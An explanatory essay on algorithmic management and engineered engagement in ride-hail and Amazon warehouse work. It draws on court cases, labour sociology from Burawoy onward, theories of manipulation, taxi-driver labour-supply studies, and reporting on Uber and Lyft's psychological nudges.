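# Algorithmic management and engineered engagement in gig and warehouse work, and what they show about AI systems that direct people

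## How apps and warehouse software manage people

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign tasks to workers and to monitor, score, pay and dismiss them. The best-known examples are ride-hail and delivery apps such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash, whose workers have little direct contact with anyone from the company. Large warehouses, above all Amazon's, also use it, with scanners and workstation screens that time each item a worker handles. The company that runs the system, called its operator, decides what the system is optimized for. Many people managed this way nonetheless describe their work as freely chosen. It is hard to judge how far they are right, because operators also use engineered engagement, which means building in features meant to make people work longer, faster or elsewhere without ordering them to.

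The term "algorithmic management" comes from research on Uber and Lyft drivers. *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) applied it to "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the institutional arrangements that support them. The researchers interviewed 21 drivers in 13 American cities and 12 passengers, and read 128 posts from drivers' forums and 132 from the companies' blogs and other communications. They matched dispatch to a human manager's role in making decisions, the map of high-priced areas to passing on information, and ratings and acceptance rates to evaluation. These features let a few managers in each city oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers.

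The definition of algorithmic management does not require artificial intelligence. Wu points out in *The New Architecture of Control* (2026) that many such systems run on if-then rules, such as showing a worker fewer jobs if their acceptance rate falls below some percentage. Others learn from data to forecast demand or adjust pay based on how workers have behaved. Wu considers the difference unimportant for the control of labor, since either kind can replace a supervisor. That seems right for the worker. The difference matters more to someone checking the system, who can read a fixed rule but may have to infer a learned one from its results.

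### A ride-hail shift

Some of the numbers below are out of date, because operators change their apps often and much of the public detail comes from interviews in 2014 and from a London court case that ended in 2021.

Drivers supply their own cars and start their unscheduled shifts by turning on the app. The time they spend logged in and waiting for a trip is standby time, which is usually unpaid.

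According to Wu, when a passenger requests a ride, Uber's dispatch software finds nearby drivers by GPS position and estimated time to the pickup. It then ranks them on traffic, predicted trip length, local supply and demand, and how they have responded to earlier offers. The chosen driver gets the offer on a phone screen with a countdown. Lee and colleagues reported that drivers had 15 seconds to accept. In London they had ten, according to the Court of Appeal's *Uber BV & ors -v- Aslam & ors* (2018), and the screen showed the passenger's first name and rating but not the destination. Stevens & Bolton's *Landmark ruling for gig economy*, a law firm's summary of the final judgment, lists withholding the destination among the ways Uber constrained drivers' choice. Newer versions of the app show the fare before the driver accepts.

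Drivers may decline trips, but each refusal lowers their acceptance rate, the share of offers they take. Lee and colleagues found that the apps counted all refusals alike, including those by women who turned down men without profile photographs at night. In the London case, the UK Supreme Court described how the software logged drivers off for ten minutes after too many refusals or cancellations.

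After accepting a ride, the driver follows the app's directions to the pickup and then to the destination. At the end of the trip, the passenger rates the driver from one to five stars. Lyft told passengers to consider whether the driver was a good navigator, and drivers complained to Lee and colleagues that passengers also marked them down for GPS errors and traffic jams. The ratings are averaged over many trips, and a driver whose average falls too low can be dismissed. Wu gives the example of a minimum of 4.6 over the last 500 rides, though the exact threshold varies by place. A driver who gets five stars from 60% of passengers and four stars from the other 40% would be exactly at that minimum.

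Uber used to set drivers' pay by a standard formula, which its *Upfront Fares, explained* describes as a base fare plus an amount for each minute and mile. The company then deducted its service fee, which was 20% for the two lead claimants in London, according to the judgment published by The National Archives. This percentage, the operator's share of what the customer pays, is called the take rate. In many places Uber has since moved to dynamic pay, which an algorithm sets for each trip. Uber's *More choice on trip requests* says that the upfront fare can depend on several factors, including real-time demand at the destination, and its *More transparency with upfront offers in Canada* describes a service fee that also varies. Drivers who knew the old formula could check a payment from the trip's time and distance, but they can't check dynamic pay this way. In The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm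 Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch warned that such a system could learn from drivers' behavior how little they would accept, though he did not claim to have found Uber doing this.

Drivers can earn more than the ordinary fare through surge pricing and bonuses. Surge pricing raises fares in areas where requests outnumber free drivers, and a colored map shows drivers where those areas are. Bonuses reward a pattern of work. Uber's Quest pays a set sum for completing a certain number of trips in a certain period, and its Consecutive Trips bonus pays for completing several in a row. Uber also offers perks through its Uber Pro program, whose California terms reserve the upper tiers for drivers who keep a rating of at least 4.75 and cancel no more than 10% of trips.

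Platforms sometimes deactivate drivers, which removes their access to the platform and amounts to dismissal. Low ratings can lead to deactivation after a series of warnings. Automated fraud and identity checks can also lead to it, and may suspend an account immediately and leave the review for later. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 Texas platform workers for *The Gig Trap* (2025). Forty said a platform had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said the platform later cleared them. Human Rights Watch takes this to indicate a high error rate. The sample was not random, so the results cannot be used to estimate a rate for drivers in general, but they do suggest that wrongful deactivations are not rare.

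### Persuasion in place of orders

A ride-hail company generally cannot roster extra drivers for a busy Friday night, as an ordinary employer would, because it treats its drivers as independent contractors. In the United States this saves it a good deal of money. According to Human Rights Watch, federal law and most state laws do not guarantee contractors a minimum wage, overtime, unemployment insurance, workers' compensation or paid sick leave. But the classification depends on the worker's independence. Under the strictest American standard, the "ABC test", a company must show among other things that the worker is free from its control and direction, so every direct order is potential evidence against it.

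Drivers do have some real freedom. Stevens & Bolton note that the UK Supreme Court credited them with a "substantial measure of autonomy and independence" because they chose when and for how long to log on. But the court also counted the ten-minute log-offs and the rating warnings as control, and it ruled in the drivers' favour.

So the operator has to make people want to be on the road at the right time and place. Price is the obvious means, and it works less well than one might expect. More than half the drivers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed paid no attention to surge pricing, often because the surge had gone by the time they arrived. Other tools supplement it:

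- Gamification is the use of points, badges, levels, streaks or contests in work that is not a game. Uber Pro's tiers are one instance.
- A rating turns a customer's impression into a number that software can act on. The customer thereby does part of a supervisor's job.
- A nudge is a prompt, default or framing that changes behavior without changing pay or forbidding anything, such as a well-timed message to a driver who is about to log off.

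Definitions of gamification vary, and the glossary in *The Gig Trap* includes incentive schemes and nudges in the term. Keeping the three separate makes the evidence easier to interpret. A Quest both pays money and sets a goal, so a driver who stays out late to finish one may be responding to either.

### The conflict over idle drivers

Operator and driver both want plenty of passengers. Where they differ is over how many drivers should be waiting for them.

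Suppose passengers in a city take 200 trips an hour and each trip pays the driver $12. If 100 drivers share the work evenly, each earns $24 an hour. If 120 drivers share it, each earns $20. The 20 new drivers earn a total of $400 an hour, all of which the first 100 would otherwise have earned. Customers wait less because the nearest free car is closer. Suppose also that a trip lasts 20 minutes and the operator keeps $4 from each. The last column shows what happens if the shorter waits attract another 20 trips an hour.

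*Illustration with invented figures: one hour in one city*

| | 100 drivers, 200 trips | 120 drivers, 200 trips | 120 drivers, 220 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's earnings per hour | $24 | $20 | $22 |
| Minutes per hour on a trip | 40 | 33 | 37 |
| Unpaid standby minutes per hour | 20 | 27 | 23 |
| Operator's revenue per hour | $800 | $800 | $880 |

Earnings would return to $24 only if trips rose to 240 an hour, in proportion to the number of drivers. At any number between 200 and 240, the operator gains and the original drivers lose. A company that paid by the hour would have to weigh the shorter waits against 20 extra wages, while a platform that pays by the trip gets the shorter waits at no extra cost. There are limits to this, since drivers quit if earnings fall far enough, and they also suffer if waits grow so long that customers give up.

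In a pilot that has since ended, Uber showed some drivers their estimated earnings "per active hour", which leaves out the time between rides. Its stated reason was that this made offers easier to compare. The figure is reasonable for that purpose but useless for deciding whether to stay on the road, since it comes to $36 in all three columns of the illustration.

It is unclear whether operators actually put too many drivers on the road. Yaseen Aslam, one of the lead claimants in the London case, says in Computer Weekly's *Uber driver Yaseen Aslam on his Supreme Court battle* that around 2015 Uber was "flooding the platform with drivers", who worked more hours for less. A Houston driver told Human Rights Watch that waits between rides had grown longer since June 2021. Both accounts are consistent with the illustration, but they come from only two drivers, one of them a litigant, and don't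 establish that it describes any actual city.

### A warehouse shift

Amazon's warehouse workers are employees or agency staff on scheduled shifts, so the company can simply tell them what to do. The software mainly measures how fast they do it. The fullest account is a December 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. It draws on internal documents and interviews with workers, and it is openly hostile to the company.

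The worker scans a badge at a station. In some buildings the station also displays the rate, which is the number of items a worker must handle per hour. Elsewhere the rate is on a whiteboard, or a manager announces it. The worker then makes the first scan, which an employee in PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers* calls the "fast start". Every later scan adds to the worker's hourly count and restarts a timer on the screen. One man told the committee's staff that he had to average 13 seconds or less between scans over the whole shift, pauses included. That is about 277 items an hour. To make up for five minutes in the restroom, he would have to average under 12 seconds per item in the other 55 minutes of the hour.

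Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas, but workers know the rate they are expected to meet, sometimes without knowing where it comes from. Fairwork (2024), a research project on working conditions, describes a British employee it calls Aleah. She could not say how the company calculated her rate, only that missing it led to coaching and possibly discipline.

When a worker stops scanning, the software records the gap. Under Amazon's current US definitions, a worker accrues "unknown idle time" while logged on but inactive, or when logged off for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason. More than an hour of it in a shift becomes "time off task" (TOT). Amazon's older, stricter *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023) required managers at its JFK8 warehouse in New York to count every gap of five minutes or more. A first total of 30 to 59 minutes in a day led to a written warning, 60 to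 119 minutes to a final warning, and two hours to termination.

In Amazon's French warehouses, gaps of more than ten minutes between scans appeared as a blue bar on supervisors' screens, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, judged that indicator illegal, together with one for pauses of one to ten minutes and one that flagged workers for going too fast if their scans were less than 1.25 seconds apart (*Employee monitoring*, 2024). PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that in December 2025 France's highest administrative court held all three indicators lawful and objected only to Amazon's keeping the data for 31 days.

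A human manager gets involved at the end of the process. On December 22, 2023, the software at one American warehouse logged 48 minutes of unknown idle time for a worker between 7:30 a.m. and 12:10 p.m. A manager asked why, in what Amazon calls a "seek to understand" conversation, and the worker mentioned several trips to the restroom. The manager excused 14 minutes for them, and the worker received a first written warning for the remaining 34. Smaller lapses have also drawn reprimands. Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) describes one for six minutes off task and another for scanning 164 items an hour against a target of about 175, though Reuters could not tell whether the notices it saw were typical.

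Managers have little discretion in such cases. According to the committee, software in at least several facilities gives junior managers a daily list of checks, and they must speak to the slowest workers every shift. Their superiors hold them accountable for doing so.

### Beyond apps and Amazon

Most people who work under this kind of software probably do so in ordinary firms. The best cross-country figures come from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, which surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The resulting paper, *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), covers 15 tools for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, from shift scheduling to performance leaderboards. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had at least one of these tools,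 compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

The OECD's own summary attributes the high totals to its broad definition, which counts a firm as an adopter even if it uses only one scheduling program. The number of tools per firm is more informative: according to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of American managers are at firms with ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms mostly have three to five. The tools closest to what Uber and Amazon do are among the less common ones outside the United States. Only 35% of the European managers reported any software for evaluating workers, compared with 69% for software that gives instructions. Across all six countries, 14% reported tools that sanction poor performance. These figures are managers' reports of what their firms have, and they do not show how much the software decides by itself.

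About 60% of managers said the tools had improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those who use them had at least one worry, most often that it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong decision.

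## Theories of why managed work can feel chosen

Michael Burawoy, a Marxist sociologist, wrote the classic account of why workers willingly put in effort for an employer, long before algorithmic management. He based *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) on his job as a machine operator in a South Chicago factory in 1974 and 1975. Industrial sociologists had mostly asked why workers held back, but Burawoy was surprised that his coworkers put in "so much effort for so little reward", as he recalled in the Social Science Bites interview *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace* (2016). His explanation was manufactured consent, the idea that the way work is organized can itself make workers willing to put in effort that serves the employer.

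### The game of making out

The factory paid workers by the piece. Management set a standard output for each job, called 100 percent, and paid extra for anything above it. For example, if the standard were 20 pieces an hour, an operator would reach 125 percent at 25 pieces and 140 percent at 28. Operators chose their own targets according to the job, the machine and their experience. Some were content with 125 percent and others were in a foul mood below 140, according to a passage from the book quoted in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (Minotakis, 2026). Workers called hitting the target "making out".

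Workers enforced a ceiling of 140 percent on one another because they expected management to tighten the standard if people regularly beat it. Foremen helped operators make out, and also went along with slowdowns when workers thought a standard was impossible. Making out is an example of a work game, a contest that workers play against themselves, others or the system while working, whether they or management devised it.

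Burawoy thought workers put in effort more for the game itself than for the bonus they could earn by playing it. The game gave workers and managers "a common interest in the outcome and in the game's continuity". He did not think coercion explained the effort, because workers were hard to fire and their pay never fell below a guaranteed minimum, however little they did.

Playing also led people to accept the rules. Someone trying to reach 140 percent has to take the standard, the piece rate and the employer's claim on the product as given, but still makes real decisions about pace and which jobs to go after. Making out relieves boredom and gives players a sense of achievement, so they want the game to continue and get angry at whatever interferes with it, such as a coworker who has taken the best machine. Conflict that might have been between workers and owners over how to divide the proceeds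 becomes conflict among workers. Another sociologist, Donald Roy, had studied the same shop in 1944 and 1945. Burawoy argued that in the thirty years between the two studies, friction had shifted away from management and toward fellow workers.

Besides the game, workers' consent came from the chance to bid for better jobs inside the company and from the rights that a union contract and grievance procedure gave them. Ride-hail drivers have few such opportunities or rights. They can move up through Uber Pro's tiers, but their job stays the same.

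When Burawoy asked his coworkers why they worked so hard, they were furious, because they did not believe they did. He took their reaction as a sign of how clever management had been. He may be right, but people who had found a comfortable pace might also resent a graduate student implying that they worked too hard.

*A Numbers Game* (Ranganathan and Benson, 2020) offers better evidence that a score can raise effort without extra pay. It studied garment workers whose output an electronic system counted in real time. Productivity rose on simple tasks even though workers got no reward for speeding up and no punishment for failing to, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Good and Bad of Measuring Worker Output in Real Time*. The workers were competing against themselves, which the researchers call "auto-gamification". Productivity fell on complex tasks because workers thought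 the count measured their work poorly. Scanning items in a warehouse is probably closer to the simple tasks. These results support Burawoy on effort, but they don't show whether workers who treat the job as a game also stop questioning its rules.

### Objections and revisions

Burawoy defined consent by what people do, and he distinguished it from legitimacy, which he called "a subjective state of mind". How work feels was not his main subject. Salzinger (2001), in *Manufacturing the Ungendered Subject*, objected that he had assumed what the work meant to people, which made his interpretation hard to check. For example, he assumed that management engaged the operators as makers of things, and he did not ask whether it engaged them as men. She also criticized him for leaving out gender and race. Burawoy had maintained that race did not matter on the shop floor, where about half the workers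 were Black and half white.

Salzinger did not think these problems invalidated the book. But her point about meaning applies equally to apps, whose trip records do not show why a driver stayed out to finish a bonus.

Other critics told Burawoy that he had described industrial work in general, not capitalism. To test this, he took a job in 1984 in a machine shop in socialist Hungary that had similar machines and also paid by the piece. Jobs there were probably more secure than in Chicago, but workers had no guaranteed minimum wage and worked harder.

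That comparison makes the theory harder to apply to ride-hail. Burawoy asked why people in Chicago worked so hard when their pay was fairly safe. Drivers without a pay floor are closer to the Hungarian workers, and the need for money may be enough to explain their hours. His theory is more useful for drivers who have another income and could easily stop.

Burawoy also argued that consent had become the main form of control in advanced capitalism, with coercion in the background. In *Manufacturing Consent revisited* (2012), he conceded that he had not anticipated the political offensive against labor in the 1980s, when President Reagan dismissed striking air-traffic controllers. Minotakis argues that coercion has since returned through insecure jobs and surveillance, and now blends with consent. Amazon's system of rates and written warnings fits Minotakis's description better than Burawoy's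 account of Chicago.

Uncertainty is another problem for the theory. Burawoy thought a work game holds people only if they have some influence over the result, and that they may stop cooperating if the outcome becomes too uncertain. The Chicago operators knew the standard for every job, but delivery riders, as Minotakis points out, have to guess where to wait and how many offers to refuse, and their pay can change suddenly. He therefore considers consent more precarious in app work than it first appears. Consent has not disappeared, though. Lindsey Cameron, who interviewed 63 ride-hail drivers about the games they play, told Knowledge at Wharton that many of them really liked the work.

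Casas González (2024), in *The Production of Workers' Consent*, found that workers at a German electronics company tried very hard to meet targets they described as unrealistic, and even organized themselves informally to do so. They also felt that the firm's success or failure was beyond their control. By Burawoy's account, they should have given up. Fear is one likely reason they didn't, since management had ordered mass layoffs a year before the researchers first visited. Casas González includes fear of job loss among several influences on workers' consent, and she doubts that freedom and coercion can be neatly separated.

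### When influence becomes manipulation

Burawoy argues that even a game workers enjoy helps to hide exploitation, so his theory does little to distinguish acceptable incentives from unacceptable ones. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several criteria for making this distinction.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, or "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". Persuasion openly gives people reasons, and coercion openly takes away their acceptable alternatives. Manipulated people don't know they are being influenced, so they may regard a decision as their own when someone else has steered it. One of the paper's opening cases is "algorithmically-nudged labor".

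The same three authors narrow the definition in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), where online manipulation means using information technology to covertly influence people by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions. It can cost people money, but the authors consider the damage to autonomy the deeper harm.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, think this moves too quickly from manipulation to lost autonomy. In their view, a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a given technology reduces autonomy. Suppose a manipulative message persuades a driver to work another hour, and the next day she decides that the hour was worth it and she would do it again. The message was still manipulative, but it is not obvious that she has lost control of her working life.

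Calo and Rosenblat (2017), in *The Taking Economy*, focus more on what the company knows and controls than on the driver's state of mind. Uber has far more information than its drivers and designs the screen where they make decisions. Calo and Rosenblat worry about "digital market manipulation", in which a firm uses these advantages against the people on its platform. They treat drivers as "entrepreneurial consumers" and propose updating consumer law to protect them. According to Vice's *It's Time to Force Uber to Tell the Government How It Works*, they want federal regulators to make the company share its algorithms and practices.

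American consumer law already forbids unfair practices. Roughly, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice can be unfair in this sense even if everyone knows about it.

*Freedom under algorithms* (2025) adds a condition, arguing that people choose freely only when they can reasonably foresee the consequences of their choices. In its example, a diner orders the healthiest dish on the menu but always gets something apparently random, so she can't use her many options to improve her health. It argues that algorithmic management makes foresight harder because advanced algorithms are unpredictable and workers can't learn to predict software the way they learn to predict a boss. The article does not specify how much foresight is enough.

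### A bonus, a hidden fare and a log-off prompt

A driver might be offered a $40 bonus for completing 20 trips by Sunday night, with the terms on the screen from the start. The offer is open, so Susser and colleagues would have no reason to call it manipulation, and drivers can foresee what they will get for finishing. That could change if the operator secretly slowed dispatch as a driver approached the twentieth trip, or used each driver's history to find the smallest bonus that would keep that person on the road. Calo and Rosenblat's criticism would apply to a bonus set from a driver's history even if its terms were clear. Clear terms would not settle the matter for Burawoy, even without hidden features, because the Chicago piece rates were also clear.

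The hidden fare is a different problem. When Uber's app hid the destination, drivers could not work out what a trip would pay. They knew this information was missing, so it is doubtful that the influence was covert. But they clearly lacked foresight, since a $6 trip and a $40 trip looked the same. An experienced driver could estimate the average fare and sensibly accept every trip, but could not pick out and refuse the ones that paid badly. Being able to do that is the main reason for an independent contractor to want the right to refuse.

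Calo and Rosenblat's concern about unequal information fits this case well, because the operator knew the destination and withheld it from drivers. In the operator's favor, drivers who can't see where a trip goes can't avoid passengers going to poor or remote neighborhoods. The legal test of unfairness would require weighing that benefit against the drivers' losses.

The log-off prompt is the hardest case. Suppose a driver tries to go offline and gets a message that they are only $8 short of $180 for the day. (Uber sent at least one such message, about a total of $330.) The message is true and easy to dismiss, and it does not make the consequences of staying harder to foresee. But $180 is just a round number. To decide whether to continue, the driver needs to know what the next hour is likely to pay, which the message leaves out.

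If the operator chose the number because people dislike stopping just short of a goal, and the driver does not realize this, the prompt meets Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation. If the driver does realize it, the prompt is closer to an ordinary advertisement. An accurate forecast of the next hour's earnings would be persuasion, and a deliberately false one would be deception. Classifying a prompt therefore requires evidence about the operator's reasons and the driver's understanding, which the screen does not show. Klenk and Hancock would want further evidence before concluding that the prompt had reduced anyone's autonomy.

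A reasonable standard would combine several of these criteria. An influence leaves a choice free if workers know about it, can roughly foresee what will follow from accepting or refusing, can refuse without a hidden penalty, and would respond in much the same way after learning how it works and why the operator uses it. The bonus passes if its terms are fixed and dispatch is neutral. The hidden fare fails because workers can't foresee what accepting will bring. Whether the prompt passes depends on whether workers would still respond to it in much the same way once it was explained to them.

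*Freedom under algorithms* mentions, but does not adopt, some philosophers' stricter view that people are unfree whenever they are subject to someone's arbitrary power. On that view, even a generous, open bonus does not make drivers free if the operator can withdraw it or deactivate their accounts at will.

### Income targeting

A message about a round number should work best on drivers who already think in daily totals. Under income targeting, people work each day until they have earned a set sum, whatever the hourly rate, so they quit early on good days and work late on bad ones. A driver with a $180 daily target, for example, would work 6 hours on a day that pays $30 an hour and 12 hours on a day that pays $15, earning $360 in total. Working 9 hours each day would earn $405 for the same 18 hours.

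*Three ways to divide 18 hours of work*

| | Hours on the $30 day | Hours on the $15 day | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at $180 each day | 6 | 12 | $360 |
| Work the same hours each day | 9 | 9 | $405 |
| Work longer on the better day | 12 | 6 | $450 |

The target costs this driver $45 compared with working nine hours each day, and $90 compared with working longer on the better day. The comparison assumes that drivers can tell early what kind of day it is. Targets also have advantages that the table omits. They are easy to follow, guard against the temptation to go home early, and suit someone with a bill to pay that night.

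Colin Camerer and three colleagues looked for this behavior in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997), using taxi drivers' trip records. They estimated the elasticity of hours, which is the percentage change in hours worked that goes with a 1% rise in hourly earnings. Standard economic theory predicts a positive elasticity when the rise is temporary, because it makes sense to work more while earnings are higher. A strict daily target implies an elasticity of −1, since drivers need twice the hours to reach it when their hourly earnings halve. The estimates were significantly negative in two of the three samples and averaged about −1 for inexperienced drivers.

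Errors in recorded hours could make longer days appear to go with lower hourly pay, even if no driver had an earnings target. If a driver earns $200 in eight hours, the true rate is $25 an hour, but if the sheet wrongly shows ten hours, the rate appears to be $20. Camerer and colleagues tried to correct for this by using other drivers' earnings on the same day to estimate the going rate.

The economist Henry Farber was not persuaded. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), he found that whether drivers stopped after a trip depended mainly on how long they had worked, with little clear effect from how much they had earned. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015), he analyzed every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers generally worked longer when earnings were higher. New drivers who responded less to earnings were more likely to leave the industry, while those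 who stayed learned to respond more.

Neil Thakral and Linh Tô offered a way to reconcile these findings in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021), suggesting that drivers have earnings targets that move during the day. They found that New York taxi drivers were more likely to stop when they had earned more, but that recent earnings mattered much more than earlier ones. If two drivers have each made $180 in eight hours, one at a steady pace and the other with the help of a lucky trip in the last hour, the lucky driver is more likely to go home. The same luck in the morning would have had less effect, because by evening the driver would have come to expect a higher total.

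Ride-hail evidence points in a similar direction to Farber's. In *Income Targeting and the Ridesharing Market* (2016), Michael Sheldon used Uber data and found that drivers worked more when hourly earnings rose, and that any income targeting faded as they gained experience. Some of that fading could come from target earners quitting, as Farber's results suggest, although Farber also saw individual drivers improve.

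Experienced drivers therefore don't seem to follow rigid daily targets. A looser, shifting target is more plausible, and beginners seem the most likely to have one. This matters to an operator with many new drivers, because drivers with an earnings target would reach it sooner when surge pricing raised their pay, and would go home when the operator most wanted them to stay. A prompt that suggested a slightly higher goal could keep them on the road. None of these studies tested such a prompt, so they show at most why one might work.

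### What would count for or against each theory

A driver may be playing a game, chasing a target and responding to a hidden influence all at once. Researchers can't separate these explanations by looking at total hours worked. They would learn more by changing one thing at a time, for example by removing a badge but keeping the bonus, or by explaining a prompt to half the drivers who receive it.

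*Predictions that evidence could test*

| Theory | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Burawoy's manufactured consent | Scores keep people working without extra pay, including people who could afford to stop. Keen players dispute the rules less. | Effort depends only on pay and financial need. Keen players object to the rules as much as anyone. |
| Hidden influence, from Susser and colleagues | A prompt loses much of its effect when drivers learn how it works and why they received it. | Drivers already understand the prompt, or respond just as strongly after an explanation. |
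| Loss of autonomy, which Klenk and Hancock want tested | Drivers who followed a prompt later reject the decision as not really theirs. | They understand what happened and still endorse the decision. |
| Unequal information and power, from Calo and Rosenblat | Company records show the operator using its data to steer drivers into choices that leave them worse off. | The operator does not use its data this way, or drivers gain when it does. |
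| The foresight condition, from *Freedom under algorithms* | Drivers predict their pay badly, and they choose different trips once they can see the fare. | Drivers predict their pay well, and seeing the fare changes little. |
| Income targeting | Among drivers with equal hours and prospects, those who have earned more that day are likelier to stop. | Hours worked and expected pay for the next hour fully explain when drivers stop. |

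## What company insiders and app messages reveal about steering drivers

A log-off prompt is easier to judge if you know why the operator sent it. Much of what the public knows about Uber's reasons for these features still comes from *How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push Its Drivers' Buttons*, Noam Scheiber's April 2017 investigation in The New York Times. He interviewed several dozen current and former Uber officials, drivers and social scientists, some of whom could explain those reasons. The article describes the app as it was up to early 2017.

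### What drivers saw

A driver who tried to log off might see the message "You're $10 away from making $330 in net earnings" and be asked if they were sure. Below were two buttons, "Go offline" and "Keep driving", with the second already highlighted. Other versions showed drivers how close they were to matching their earnings at the same point a week earlier.

Uber paid no bonus for reaching $330, so the last $10 would come from ordinary fares. According to Scheiber, the message was meant to exploit people's preoccupation with goals, apparently including goals someone else has just suggested. Uber kept a car on the road and took its share of any further fares. If Scheiber is right about the purpose, whether the prompt was manipulative depends on whether drivers recognized that purpose, which officials could not have known.

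Uber sent new drivers friendlier messages. Many were quitting before they completed the 25 rides needed for a signing bonus, so officials in some cities began congratulating them on being almost halfway there. People tend to keep going when they can see a goal getting closer. Uber's data scientists had found that drivers quit much less often after 25 rides, so the company could hope to keep those who got that far and spend less on replacing them.

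That finding doesn't prove that reaching 25 rides made anyone stay. Suppose 1,000 people sign up and 400 of them will dislike the work, and most of those 400 find this out in their first 20 rides. Quitting will drop sharply after that even if the 25th ride changes nobody's mind, because most of the people who dislike the job will have left. Coaxing the rest of them to 25 rides might only delay their quitting until they had collected the bonus for reaching that goal.

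Uber drivers could earn badges for things like "Excellent Service" and "Above and Beyond", the latter shown with a cartoon of a rocket. The badges had no cash value, but they appealed to drivers' wish for recognition, and Uber stood to get more attentive service without paying extra for it.

The most plainly deceptive technique came from local managers, not software. Some male managers texted drivers, most of whom were men, under a woman's name because they had found that more drivers responded. John P. Parker, who worked in Uber's Dallas office in 2014 and 2015, described a "Laura" who would tell drivers that a concert was about to let out and that they should head over. Uber got cars to the venue without paying drivers extra to go there. The tip may well have been accurate and useful, but drivers who found out that Laura did not exist would probably have trusted her next message less.

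Uber also used maps to steer drivers. Drivers had learned from surge pricing that colored areas paid more, and Scheiber reported that the company showed them other maps that looked much the same, which a driver could easily mistake for a promise of higher fares. For example, if 30 people outside a stadium want rides and only 20 drivers are nearby, fares are about to surge. If a map draws in ten more drivers beforehand, all 30 passengers get a car at the ordinary price, and no driver gets the surge fare that the map seemed to indicate. Uber gives up its share of the higher fares but gains shorter waits and happier passengers.

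### Lyft's test of gains and losses

In 2013, when Lyft drivers could still sign up for shifts in advance, the company hired consultants to get more of them to work at busy times. The consultants showed one group of inexperienced drivers how much more they would make, about $15 an hour, by moving from a slow period such as Tuesday morning to a busy one such as Friday night. They showed another group the same amount as money they were losing by staying with the slow period. The second message did more to increase the number of busy hours drivers signed up for.

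Kristen Berman, one of the consultants, attributed the result to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Both groups learned about the same $15, so neither better information nor better pay explains the difference. The test is therefore the best evidence in Scheiber's article that phrasing alone could change drivers' plans. But it measured the hours new drivers scheduled, not the hours they worked, and the article does not report the size of the difference.

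Berman told Scheiber that Lyft decided not to use the loss framing, and he took this as a sign that the company had set limits on how it would use its power. Lyft may also have worried that drivers would resent constant reminders of money they were missing. The message might not have hurt drivers, since Friday nights did pay more. But the $15 difference reflected the number of drivers already working on Fridays. If enough others had switched, the gap would have narrowed, and much of the benefit would have gone to passengers and Lyft.

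Lyft has continued to test messages on drivers. Kristen Berman co-founded the behavioral design company Irrational Labs in 2013, according to Mind the Product's *Kristen Berman*. Irrational Labs' *Doubling New Engagement With Lyft's Women+ Connect Feature* describes a later project in which the firm tested three messages for Lyft about a feature that helps match women and nonbinary drivers with women and nonbinary riders. One message explained the feature in neutral terms. Getting drivers to notice an option is a milder aim than getting them to change their hours, though the methods are similar.

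### Forward dispatch and the pause button

Forward dispatch means offering a driver the next trip before the current one ends. Uber's *Less Downtime* (2016) presented it as a way to skip the wait between trips, "meaning more time driving and earning". For example, if trips last 20 minutes and pay $12 each, a driver who waits ten minutes after every trip completes two an hour and earns $24. Without the waits, the same driver would complete three and earn $36. Passengers gain too, because a car about to finish a nearby trip may be closer than any idle one.

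Forward dispatch also removes the break between rides, when drivers would most naturally stop. The next request arrives while the passenger is still in the car, so a driver who accepts it has committed to another ride before the current one ends. Kevin Fan, then Lyft's director of product, told Scheiber that drivers sign off when business is slow, and added, "We want to make sure they're constantly busy." Scheiber compared the feature to Netflix automatically starting the next episode.

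Drivers complained that the trips never stopped, even for a bathroom break. Uber responded with a button that let drivers pause new requests during a trip. But forward dispatch started again once the driver returned and accepted another ride, so drivers who preferred one trip at a time had to press the button during every trip. Netflix, by contrast, let viewers turn off autoplay permanently.

Uber now calls these "back-to-back" trips, and they remain the default. Uber's *Information about back-to-back trips* tells drivers that they don't need to turn the feature on. Its *Information about back-to-back deliveries* says that couriers begin getting the requests automatically, usually within a few days of starting work, and can stop them with a button that has a hand on it. The rival app Hopp also turns on back-to-back rides by default. Its drivers can stop them after accepting a ride, but they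 still get ordinary requests once that ride ends.

### "Icing on the cake"

Michael Amodeo, an Uber spokesman, defended the company to Scheiber by pointing out that any driver "can stop work literally at the tap of a button". Uber also played down the psychological effects of its features as "icing on the cake".

Amodeo was right, even about the $330 message, which had a button for going offline. But Scheiber's point was that the app made continuing easier than stopping, not that Uber prevented anyone from leaving. Uber's own account supports him, since an official told him that the default was for drivers to do as much work as there was, although nobody was obliged to. Uber had little reason to choose that default unless it expected some drivers to go along with it. The complaints about forward dispatch also suggest that, for a while, stopping was not easy even with a one-tap button.

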